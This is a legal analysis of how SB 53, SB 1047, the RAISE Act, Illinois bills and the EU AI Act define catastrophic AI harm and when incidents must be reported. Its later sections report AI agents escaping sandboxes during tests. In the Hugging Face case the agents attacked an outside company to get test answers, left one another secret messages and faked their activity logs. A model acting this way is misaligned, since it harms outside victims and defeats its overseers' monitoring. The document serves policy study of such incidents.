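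It is less certain whether a model could provide expert-level assistance with a weapon. The legislature did not specify the kind of expert, and a graduate student sets a much lower standard than a veteran of a state weapons programme. A model can also answer isolated questions well but fail to detect, over weeks of conversation, that a user has misunderstood an important step. "Expert-level" describes the quality of the help rather than its effect, and even excellent advice may be useless to someone who can't carry it out.

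Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a condition that does not apply to weapons. SB 1047 had also covered a model that gave a human hacker "precise instructions" for attacking critical infrastructure. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 was broader still. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft's list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about supervision.

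The enacted version leaves out a large class of attacks, those that people supervise. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write malware, chooses the hospitals to attack and approves every step. If 60 patients die because the hospitals lose their systems, the deaths exceed the harm floor but don't count under this route. If NotPetya's makers had used a frontier model as a programming assistant, its damage also would not have counted under SB 53, whatever its cost.

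Both states made the supervision condition stricter as their bills advanced. SB 1047, New York's bill as introduced and the July draft of SB 53 all referred to "limited" human oversight or intervention, but the later texts say "no meaningful". If a thief names a target, starts a model and returns ten hours later to find that it has emptied the target's accounts, human involvement was certainly limited, but a court would have to decide whether choosing the target made it meaningful. If it did, that one instruction would take an otherwise autonomous theft outside the definition.

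California also shortened the list of crimes. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act covered any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. SB 53 covers only conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, so it leaves out arson and manslaughter. Suppose an unsupervised model running a chemical plant disregarded alarms and the resulting fire killed 60 workers. A prosecutor might charge a human manager who did the same with involuntary manslaughter, or with murder if the manager knew of the danger to life and consciously ignored it. SB 53 would cover the model's conduct only if it would count as murder, and the legislature did not explain how to decide what an AI model knew or ignored.

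Finally, harm can count if the model evades the control of its developer or user, even if no weapon or crime is involved. If the model at the chemical plant had blocked the engineers' attempts to shut it down, the deaths could count whether or not its conduct amounted to murder. The act does not define evasion, but the term probably covers a model that disables a safety limit to finish its task and probably excludes one that misses a stop command because the network is down. The earlier laws treated loss of control mainly as a warning sign or something to test for, and counted the resulting harm only if it fitted another category.

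### The catch-all in SB 1047

The Oklahoma City bombing would very likely have qualified under SB 1047's clause for other grave harms if a covered model had materially enabled it. The clause could also have applied to dangers nobody had thought of in 2024, which is the main argument for including such a clause.

A developer, however, could never have been sure that its list of such harms was complete, and it would have had to compare them with "mass casualties", a term that was undefined. SB 53's closed list makes it easier for a company to plan its assessments and for an outsider to notice if an assessment is missing.

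A closed list excludes some very large accidents. Suppose hospital staff follow a model's mistaken advice on dosage during an emergency vaccination campaign, and 70 patients die. Nobody made a weapon, the staff supervised the work, and the model did not evade anyone's control. The deaths exceed SB 53's casualty figure but fit none of its three routes.

### Information that is already public

A law may exclude even an incident that fits one of the routes. SB 53 does not count risks from information a model provides if the same information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The first RAISE Act had no such exclusion. SB 1047 had a differently worded one, and its wording led to a dispute over how much it protected developers.

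SB 1047 excluded harms from information a model provided only if that information was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" without a covered model. Critics thought this exception protected developers very little. Much of what an attacker needs is in specialist journals that an ordinary person wouldn't know how to find or read. If a model explained those journals clearly and a user built a weapon, its developer might have been responsible for a critical harm. A biology lecturer whose online videos had taught the same user would normally face no liability, and the critics saw no good reason for the difference.

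Defenders replied that the bill's wording concerned what an ordinary person could access, not what that person already knew. Anyone can open a published paper, and smaller models, which the bill did not cover, could help explain it. They also argued that a model giving one person step-by-step help is more like a private tutor than a lecturer. Investigators would want to know whether a tutor who spent months helping a student with a weapon was an accomplice.

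The defenders were right about the words "publicly accessible", but the critics had a fair point about "reasonably" and "ordinary person", because a paper may be open to everyone and still not be reasonably accessible to someone who does not know it exists.

SB 53 drops SB 1047's reference to an ordinary person, which helps developers, but two other changes work against them. First, the public source must contain the information in substantially similar form, so facts scattered across 40 papers may not protect a developer whose model combines them into one clear protocol. Second, the source cannot be a foundation model. Under SB 1047, the developer of a covered model would not have been responsible for harm from information that a smaller model could also supply. SB 53 prevents that, although it is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as a public source once someone posts it on a public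 website.

The exclusion applies only to information, so it probably covers less than it first appears to. If a user describes a failed virus culture and the model works out what went wrong, the diagnosis of that particular culture is not in a textbook, even if every fact in the answer is. Troubleshooting like this is a large part of what experts do, so it would also be a large part of "expert-level assistance".

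The exclusion also differs most from the hazardous capability test on this point. The 2024 draft required the developer to compare how hard the attack would be with and without a model, whereas SB 53's exclusion requires it to compare only what information is available. A model might tell a user something new that makes no practical difference, because the hard part is growing the virus. It might also help a great deal by explaining things that have been in libraries for decades.

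The act's other two exclusions are narrower. One excludes harm from lawful activity by the federal government, such as a military operation that uses a frontier model, but not by state or foreign governments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exclusion among the changes legislators made in response to the bill's opponents. The other excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

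### The single-incident rule

SB 53 requires the casualties or damage to arise from a "single incident" but does not define the term. SB 1047 had no general single-incident requirement, and its clause on critical infrastructure expressly covered a "series of cyberattacks". The first RAISE Act had no such requirement either.

Some past attacks would presumably count as a single incident. The Tokyo sarin attackers struck five trains in one coordinated operation on one morning. NotPetya damaged hundreds of companies, but its makers released it through one software update and it spread within hours. The anthrax letters of 2001 are harder to classify, because the sender posted them in at least two batches about three weeks apart.

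It could be much harder to decide whether theft by an AI model counts. Suppose a company gives a frontier model access to email and payment systems and leaves it unsupervised. Over six weeks, the model sends false invoices to 20,000 small businesses, and each pays $60,000, for a total of $1.2 billion. Stolen money is lost property, theft by false pretense is on the act's list, and nobody supervised the model. If the risk was also foreseeable and material, the only remaining issue is whether the 20,000 thefts are one incident.

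There is a good case that the invoices count as a single incident. One model carried out one plan with one method, and the definition refers to a model "engaging in conduct", which can easily cover repeated acts. The act's liberal-construction clause also supports this reading, since the act's purposes include protecting the public from catastrophic harm by AI. Software does much of its damage through repetition. If every invoice were a separate incident, a model could steal any amount of money without reaching the floor by taking it in small amounts.

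California's criminal law offers some support. In *People v. Bailey* (1961), the state's Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to combine several small thefts into one grand theft if the thief had acted on a single intention and plan.

The drafting history, however, supports a narrower reading. In July 2025 the bill covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The invoices are plainly a scheme and a course of conduct, but by September the bill contained only "single incident". When legislators delete words that would have covered a case, courts often infer that they meant to leave it out, and don't usually restore the deleted words through a liberal reading of the rest.

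The ordinary meaning of "single" also favours the developer. Each theft had its own victim and date, and would have been complete if the model had stopped there. Most people would call this a crime wave, not an incident. The criminal cases are mixed, because the same court held in *People v. Whitmer* (2014) that separate thefts can be separate crimes even when they belong to one scheme. A narrow reading would still leave the theft route with a purpose, since hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in one operation in February 2025.

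Supporters of the broader reading can answer that legislators may have dropped "scheme, or course of conduct" because they thought "incident" already covered both. The committee's September analysis does not settle this, because it says legislators were "narrowing and refining various definitions" without explaining the deletion. That description could fit either a change in meaning or a change in wording alone.

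A court would probably find that the invoices did not count as a single incident. The deleted words described them almost exactly, and the liberal-construction clause is too general to outweigh the deletion. The result would likely change if the model had broken into one payment processor and emptied 20,000 accounts in a night, because the same losses to the same victims would then come from one break-in at one time.

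Insurance disputes show how uncertain such judgments can be. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers disagreed over whether the two plane crashes were one "occurrence" or two, with billions of dollars at stake. In 2004 one jury found a single occurrence for some of the insurers and another jury found two for others, partly because the policies differed.

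The invoices would have been a simpler case under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, because the total was above both floors and neither text required the harm to come from a single incident. Under SB 53, a model could steal $900 million from each of 19 banks, several months apart, for a total of $17.1 billion, and none of the thefts would reach the floor if a court treated each one as a separate incident.

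## What the definition triggers before and after harm

Legislators have attached very different consequences to nearly the same definition. If a developer tests a new model and concludes that it poses a catastrophic risk, SB 53 does not forbid releasing it, provided the developer follows its own published safety plan and doesn't mislead anyone about the danger. The first RAISE Act, which used the similar term "critical harm", would have prohibited the release if the risk was unreasonable. One Illinois bill would have used a similar definition to protect developers from lawsuits.

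### Duties before anyone is hurt

SB 1047 would similarly have barred developers from offering a covered model to the public, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The June 2025 text from the New York State Senate banned deployment in a single sentence. It also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and it let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a violation as well as fine the company.

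Under a ban, the harm floor affects whether a company may release a model. Judges would have had to decide whether the chance of an unprecedented disaster was unreasonable, and would probably have relied on the developer's own tests. The enacted laws avoid that problem by regulating what a developer publishes and whether it keeps its promises.

| | First RAISE Act | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | SB 315 |
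|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

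SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model, covering basics such as its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must publish a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and protects unreleased models from theft. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no standards for these disclosures, so a weak framework can be legal. But the developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it does not.

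An early dispute over SB 53 concerned this duty. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group claimed that the model had reached that level and that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous (Fortune, 2026).

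This dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on what OpenAI had promised, not on whether the model could harm 50 people. A company that makes vaguer promises is harder to catch breaking them. A developer may also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Large developers must also deal with the risks of using their models internally, and send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. In AGORA's copy of the act, the provision that lets the office pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to other parts of government does not mention these summaries. New York's office may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, criticise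 restrictions on sharing, arguing that the federal government is better placed than a state agency to act on a national security threat.

New York and Illinois have one rule that can keep a large developer from operating. The developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement mainly covers ownership, addresses and contact details, so a developer can satisfy the rule no matter how dangerous its model is.

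The Illinois audit is still a compliance audit, although it is closer to a safety check. Morrison Foerster describes it as a safety audit of frontier models, but under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and transparency requirements. A developer that sets its capability threshold too high could pass by following its framework exactly.

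The audit should still catch some problems that regulators in the other states might miss. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must describe any material deviation, and must assess whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to carry out its plan. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

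### Four kinds of critical safety incident

After something goes wrong, the main duty is to report it, but only if it is a critical safety incident. California, New York and Illinois all use the same four categories of critical safety incident.

| Incident | Minimum harm | Probably reportable | Probably not reportable in this category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights | One death or bodily injury | Thieves copy a model and use it to poison one person | Spies copy a model and nobody is hurt |
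| A catastrophic risk that materialises | Probably the full harm floor | An unsupervised model destroys $2 billion of data in one attack | A model helps with a nerve agent attack that kills 12 people |
| Loss of control | One death or bodily injury | A model ignores a stop command and a machine breaks a worker's finger | A model escapes and steals $900 million |
| Deception of the developer | None | A model forges monitoring records to hide attempts to break into power grids | A model lies in a test designed to find out whether it lies |

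The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model and can try to remove its safeguards, so a theft can be dangerous long before it hurts anyone. The developer would have to report the theft only once it resulted in death or bodily injury, and by then might be unable to trace the harm to the stolen copy.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly, to include damage to or loss of property. This definition affects which employees the act protects, since they must be responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. It does not extend the company's duty to report.

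Whether the statute covers the nerve agent attack in the table depends on how one reads "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The more natural reading is that a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises only when there are more than 50 casualties, and Arnold and Llerena also treat the full figures as the test. One could argue instead that the risk materialised when the attacker released the agent, and that only luck kept the number of dead to 12.

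If they are right, the developer might have no duty to report an attack in which its model gave expert help with a chemical weapon and 12 people died. The attack involved no stolen weights, no loss of control, and no deception of the developer by the model. The developer would have to report the broken finger, because loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person. A partly failed chemical attack would be at least as useful a warning as the escapes from control that legislators presumably wanted to learn about early.

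Deception is the only category with no minimum harm, and it has the most conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk. The harm floor still affects this category indirectly, because the developer has to consider whether the deception makes an event above the floor more likely.

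The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would remove the injury requirement for any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and for any loss of control, according to the text from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The spies' theft and the escaped model in the table would therefore both be reportable.

### Deadlines and penalties

California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, while Illinois's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer learns enough to have a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The two deadlines can therefore fall more than 12 days apart. Suppose a machine under a model's control injures a technician on 1 March. Engineers suspect from the logs that day that the model ignored a stop command, but they confirm it only on 20 March. California's deadline would arguably be 4 April, while Illinois's could be 4 March.

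New York's law has two starting points, joined by "or": when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, and when it has grounds for a reasonable belief that one has. A company might try to choose the later one, but a court would probably hold it to the earlier one, since the reasonable-belief clause would otherwise add almost nothing.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule does not cover an imminent danger unless the event already counts as a critical safety incident. A developer that discovers a user is a day away from releasing a nerve agent may therefore have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone, because no one has been hurt yet and the model has not deceived the developer.

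The reports can be very short. California's form asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. California's first annual summary, with anonymised and combined figures, is due from 1 January 2027. The public therefore can't check whether a particular company has filed a report unless the company or an official discloses it.

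Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalties for failing to do so apply only to large frontier developers. A company that trains a model above the computing threshold and earns $400 million a year must report incidents but faces no specific fine if it doesn't.

For a large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. According to Latham & Watkins, Illinois caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as does New York's amended act. Developers face these penalties for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the framework, not for the harm itself. A developer that met all those duties would owe nothing under SB 53 even if its model contributed to 5,000 deaths, although victims could still sue under other laws.

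### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off safety filters and confined the agents to an isolated environment, or sandbox. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

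SB 53 was already in force, but New York's and Illinois's reporting duties were not. The attack caused no known physical injury and only limited financial loss, so only the deception category could apply.

In July, Arnold and Llerena examined the conditions for deception. They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques by trying to pass their developer's test with stolen answers, but public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They also thought the attack arguably fell outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, since OpenAI had been testing hacking skills on a confined task. They thought the hardest condition to meet was an increase in catastrophic risk, because the harm was so far from mass injury or $1 billion in damage.

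The exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only if the test was designed to produce that deception. KQED's account makes it sound broader by describing the law as excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. If the escaped agents had injured someone, OpenAI could not have relied on the exclusion.

The evidence of deception became stronger in late August. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

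Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique, at least if OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents. The company could reply that the agents faked them to pass a test, not to subvert its monitoring. That distinction might not help much, because an agent that hides how it passed a test also has to avoid being caught by whoever is checking.

It is harder to decide whether the attack demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. The definition includes unsupervised cyberattacks, and these agents had attacked a real company together and concealed some of what they did. Many developers download files from Hugging Face, so an intruder there might be able to spread malicious code widely, as NotPetya's makers did through accounting software. However, the agents were looking for test answers, and harm that might have happened does not "demonstrate" an increase in risk. Officials could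 reasonably disagree, but the August findings strengthened the case for treating the attack as reportable.

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, had already testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His statement is the state's position, not a court ruling. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation.

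If the attack had been reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 21 July, the day it published its first account, California would have required a report by 5 August, while a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 24 July. Under a reasonable-belief test, the reporting period might have started much earlier, because Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, could not determine what the company should have known, because they had agreed to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July and not to investigate OpenAI's response.

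### The same attack under the earlier bills

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He wrote the bill and is campaigning on AI safety, so he is not neutral, but the text of the first RAISE Act supports his view. Its list of incidents, which closely resembled SB 1047's, included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. Both descriptions fit agents that escape a sandbox to attack an outside company.

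The incident also had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". OpenAI could have contested that it did, but this would have been easier for the state to show than SB 53's deception test. The state did not have to prove that the increase in risk was material or that the agents meant to fool their developer.

The release bans would not have prevented the attack, because New York's definition of deployment excluded evaluating a model and SB 1047 made a similar exception for reasonable evaluation. Supporters of SB 1047 point instead to its other requirements, which Mission Local says included a kill switch and yearly outside audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that these could have led to better precautions. His claim is plausible but hard to test, since an auditor might have checked OpenAI's procedures without finding the flaw in its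 sandbox.

### Other breaches in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests since April. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the company had misconfigured the evaluations. Without an injury or an enormous loss, the incidents could again qualify only under the deception category. That category seems to fit less well than in OpenAI's case, because a model that attacks a real target after its evaluators fail to isolate it has not necessarily deceived them.

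Meta disclosed similar breaches. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that none of these events triggered SB 53. Mission Local reaches the same conclusion about the Anthropic and Meta breaches, and about a May incident in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. These conclusions come from news organisations. California officials have publicly given a specific answer only about the Hugging Face attack.

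A breach of a government health portal could fall into the same gap. If an agent read a million patients' records, many people would consider the breach a serious harm, but it would not by itself cause death or bodily injury. The developer would probably have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the company in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

A test of Anthropic's Mythos model in April illustrates the purpose of the exclusion for evaluations. KQED reports that a researcher challenged an early version to escape an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. If it had deceived Anthropic's monitoring to escape, the exclusion would probably have applied, because the researcher had asked for an escape. The exclusion might not have covered deception during the later steps, which the researcher hadn't requested.

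### Arguments over a broader reporting duty

Arnold and Llerena object that SB 53 makes a developer establish too much before it has to report. Officials often need the details of an incident to decide whether a model was deceptive or whether catastrophic risk has risen, but under the current definition they receive those details only if the developer has already established this. If the incident kills or injures more than 50 people, the government will probably know about it without a report.

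Arnold and Llerena would have developers report events that reveal something unexpected, show advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose security failures. A broad duty could overwhelm officials with minor reports, and the Office of Emergency Services reasonably points out that not every breach at an AI company concerns catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena reply that a short report takes little effort, so a broad category is reasonable for basic notices, while the current narrow categories could trigger more demanding disclosures. They would also give agencies power to investigate and to adjust the rules.

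Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had joined the calls for change, publicly asking California to strengthen SB 53 a month after the attack. Governor Newsom's office has defended the act by saying that the state can update it as threats evolve. However, the act's yearly review does not cover the list of incidents, so the legislature would have to change that list itself.

### Using the harm floor to limit liability

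In Illinois, another bill would have used a harm floor to decide when victims could not sue. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in property. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

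Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, while negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The bill would therefore have protected a careless developer that had not recognised the danger. It would also have waived the publication requirements if the developer foresaw no material difference from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way.

Under this rule, a larger disaster could cost a developer less. If a careless company's model helped an attacker kill 99 people and courts awarded $5 million for each death, the company could owe $495 million. If the attack killed 100 people instead, the company would owe nothing, provided it had met the bill's conditions. A lower floor would therefore have given developers more protection under SB 3444, whereas under SB 53 it would give them more risks to assess.

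OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. An Anthropic official called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). That was an exaggeration, since developers would still have been liable for reckless conduct and for harms below the floor. But the bill would have removed ordinary negligence claims for the worst disasters it covered.

Another critic, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). As he described it, the poll question did not mention that companies would have to publish safety documents or that reckless companies would lose the protection, so support for the actual bill might have been higher.

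The argument for such a bill is that protection from liability gives developers a reason to publish and follow a safety protocol. Without that protection, a developer facing unlimited claims after a disaster may be unable to buy enough insurance. SB 3444 also let a company with a similar protocol qualify by accepting European safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. These options could have brought more outside scrutiny without a new state regulator.

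SB 3444 would have been much worse for victims than the American law on nuclear accidents. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has capped nuclear operators' liability for an accident, but it also requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool that pays victims. SB 3444 had no such fund. Victims would have had to seek compensation from the attacker, who might have no money, or from another party the bill didn't protect.

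According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* record, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. Three days earlier, Senator Mary Edly-Allen had filed a version of SB 315 with the transparency duties and audits that Illinois later enacted. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which contains her text, preserved victims' existing rights to sue.

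## How the EU AI Act defines severe harm

The EU AI Act has no equivalent of the American harm floors, although it deals with several of the same dangers and has a well-known numerical threshold. None of its definitions contains a number of casualties or a sum of money. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of those definitions, defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, with no minimum for either.

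The act's 10^25 threshold is a number of training operations, not a floor for harm. The €1 million figure in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, is not a floor either. It is the budget of a hypothetical group of hackers whom companies should be able to keep out. The Code mentions euros of damage only in a sample format for a risk estimate, with letters where the numbers would go.

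### Systemic risk

The act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". A systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and pass it on to users.

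Read literally, the market condition could exclude some disasters. A chemical attack that killed 200 people in one town might barely affect trade between EU countries. But a company that has signed the Code could hardly dismiss the risk on that ground, because the Code lists chemical attacks among the systemic risks that every signatory must assess.

The condition about advanced models makes the definition relative to what other models can do. If free, older models one day gave hackers as much help as the best commercial ones, that help would arguably no longer be specific to the most advanced models, even though more people could misuse it.

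The EU AI Act treats scale differently from SB 53, which requires the harm to come from a single incident. If 50 gangs each used the same model in a separate attack that killed three people and caused €400 million in damage, the total would be 150 deaths and €20 billion in damage. Under SB 53, a court would probably treat the attacks as 50 incidents, each below the floor. Under the European definition, one model's ability to enable so many attacks is a reason to call the risk systemic.

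### What the compute threshold decides

A model's "provider", usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, is responsible for the duties on systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips that needed 116 days to reach California's threshold would pass the European one in under 12 days.

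That calculation does not measure harm. Two companies could each train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, one using everything it can find and the other first removing papers on dangerous viruses. The presumption applies to both models, even if only the first can help someone grow a virus. A provider may contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The second company could try this, but it might fail if its model is still very good at hacking.

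A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations falls outside the presumption, regardless of its hacking ability, but the Commission could still designate it. The criteria for designation, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, begin with the model's number of parameters, its training data and its training compute.

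According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the compute threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies develop. Recital 111, part of the act's explanatory preamble, goes further and calls for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and its systemic risk, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya. Compute is a poor predictor of risk, which also depends on the model's safeguards and on who can use it.

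The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks without a new act of parliament, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The threshold was still 10^25 after *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus", amended other parts of the act in July.

### How companies identify and accept risks

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the detailed method. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its Safety and Security chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the act.

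Signatories must always assess four named risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model enables an attack or accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

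The first three resemble SB 53's routes to harm but are broader. They cover accidents with dangerous materials as well as weapons, and cyberattacks even if a human hacker directs them. Manipulation has no counterpart in SB 53.

The Code's descriptions of weapons and cyberattack risks include uplift, meaning that a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they could achieve. This is close to the "significantly more difficult" test in the early draft of SB 1047.

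Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They must consider several examples, including major accidents, environmental damage, loss of privacy, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power, but they don't have to treat each one as systemic.

Next, the company writes scenarios for each risk, gathers outside information, tests the model and works out how the harm could come about. It must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Samwald and colleagues allow the estimate to be a range, such as a 1–2% chance of €100–500 million in damage, or a single word, such as "moderate".

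To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company defines risk tiers in advance. These tiers must be measurable and stated in terms of the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The tiers may also include risk estimates. The company may use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four named ones.

On the imaginary virology test, for example, a company could start a tier at 40%, the average score of working virologists. The Code also requires a safety margin, partly because evaluators may fail to draw out everything a model can do, so the company might apply the tier's safeguards from 35%. It would have to justify why the risk is acceptable with those safeguards, but it would not have to convert either score into expected casualties.

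A signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, delay or withdraw it. This is stronger than SB 53, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET thinks that setting the criteria beforehand prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release, but it does so only partly, because a signatory can update its framework if it records how and why.

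The American laws set a minimum size of harm but give no method for estimating it. The Code requires companies to estimate the size of a harm, but it doesn't treat any size as automatically too large. If two companies each estimated a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, one could accept the risk and the other reject it, and the Code has no figure for deciding which was right.

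In one case, the Code lets test scores directly reduce a company's duties. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that has been through the full process if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases. The company must also foresee no materially different scenario and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. It can then skip some duties, including giving outside evaluators free access for monitoring that risk. This comparison avoids the need to estimate harm from scores, but it works only if the older model was safe enough and the benchmarks measure what is relevant to the risk.

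### When one death is enough

The act's term for harm that has already happened is "serious incident". It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

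One death is therefore enough. The model doesn't have to help with a weapon, escape control or act without supervision.

The Code gives signatories different deadlines for different kinds of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
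| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each period starts when the company learns, or thinks it reasonably likely, that its model contributed to the incident. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company has twice as long to report a death as a stolen model, so the deadlines do not simply follow the severity of the harm. One possible reason is that thieves can keep using a stolen model, which makes an early report more useful to officials.

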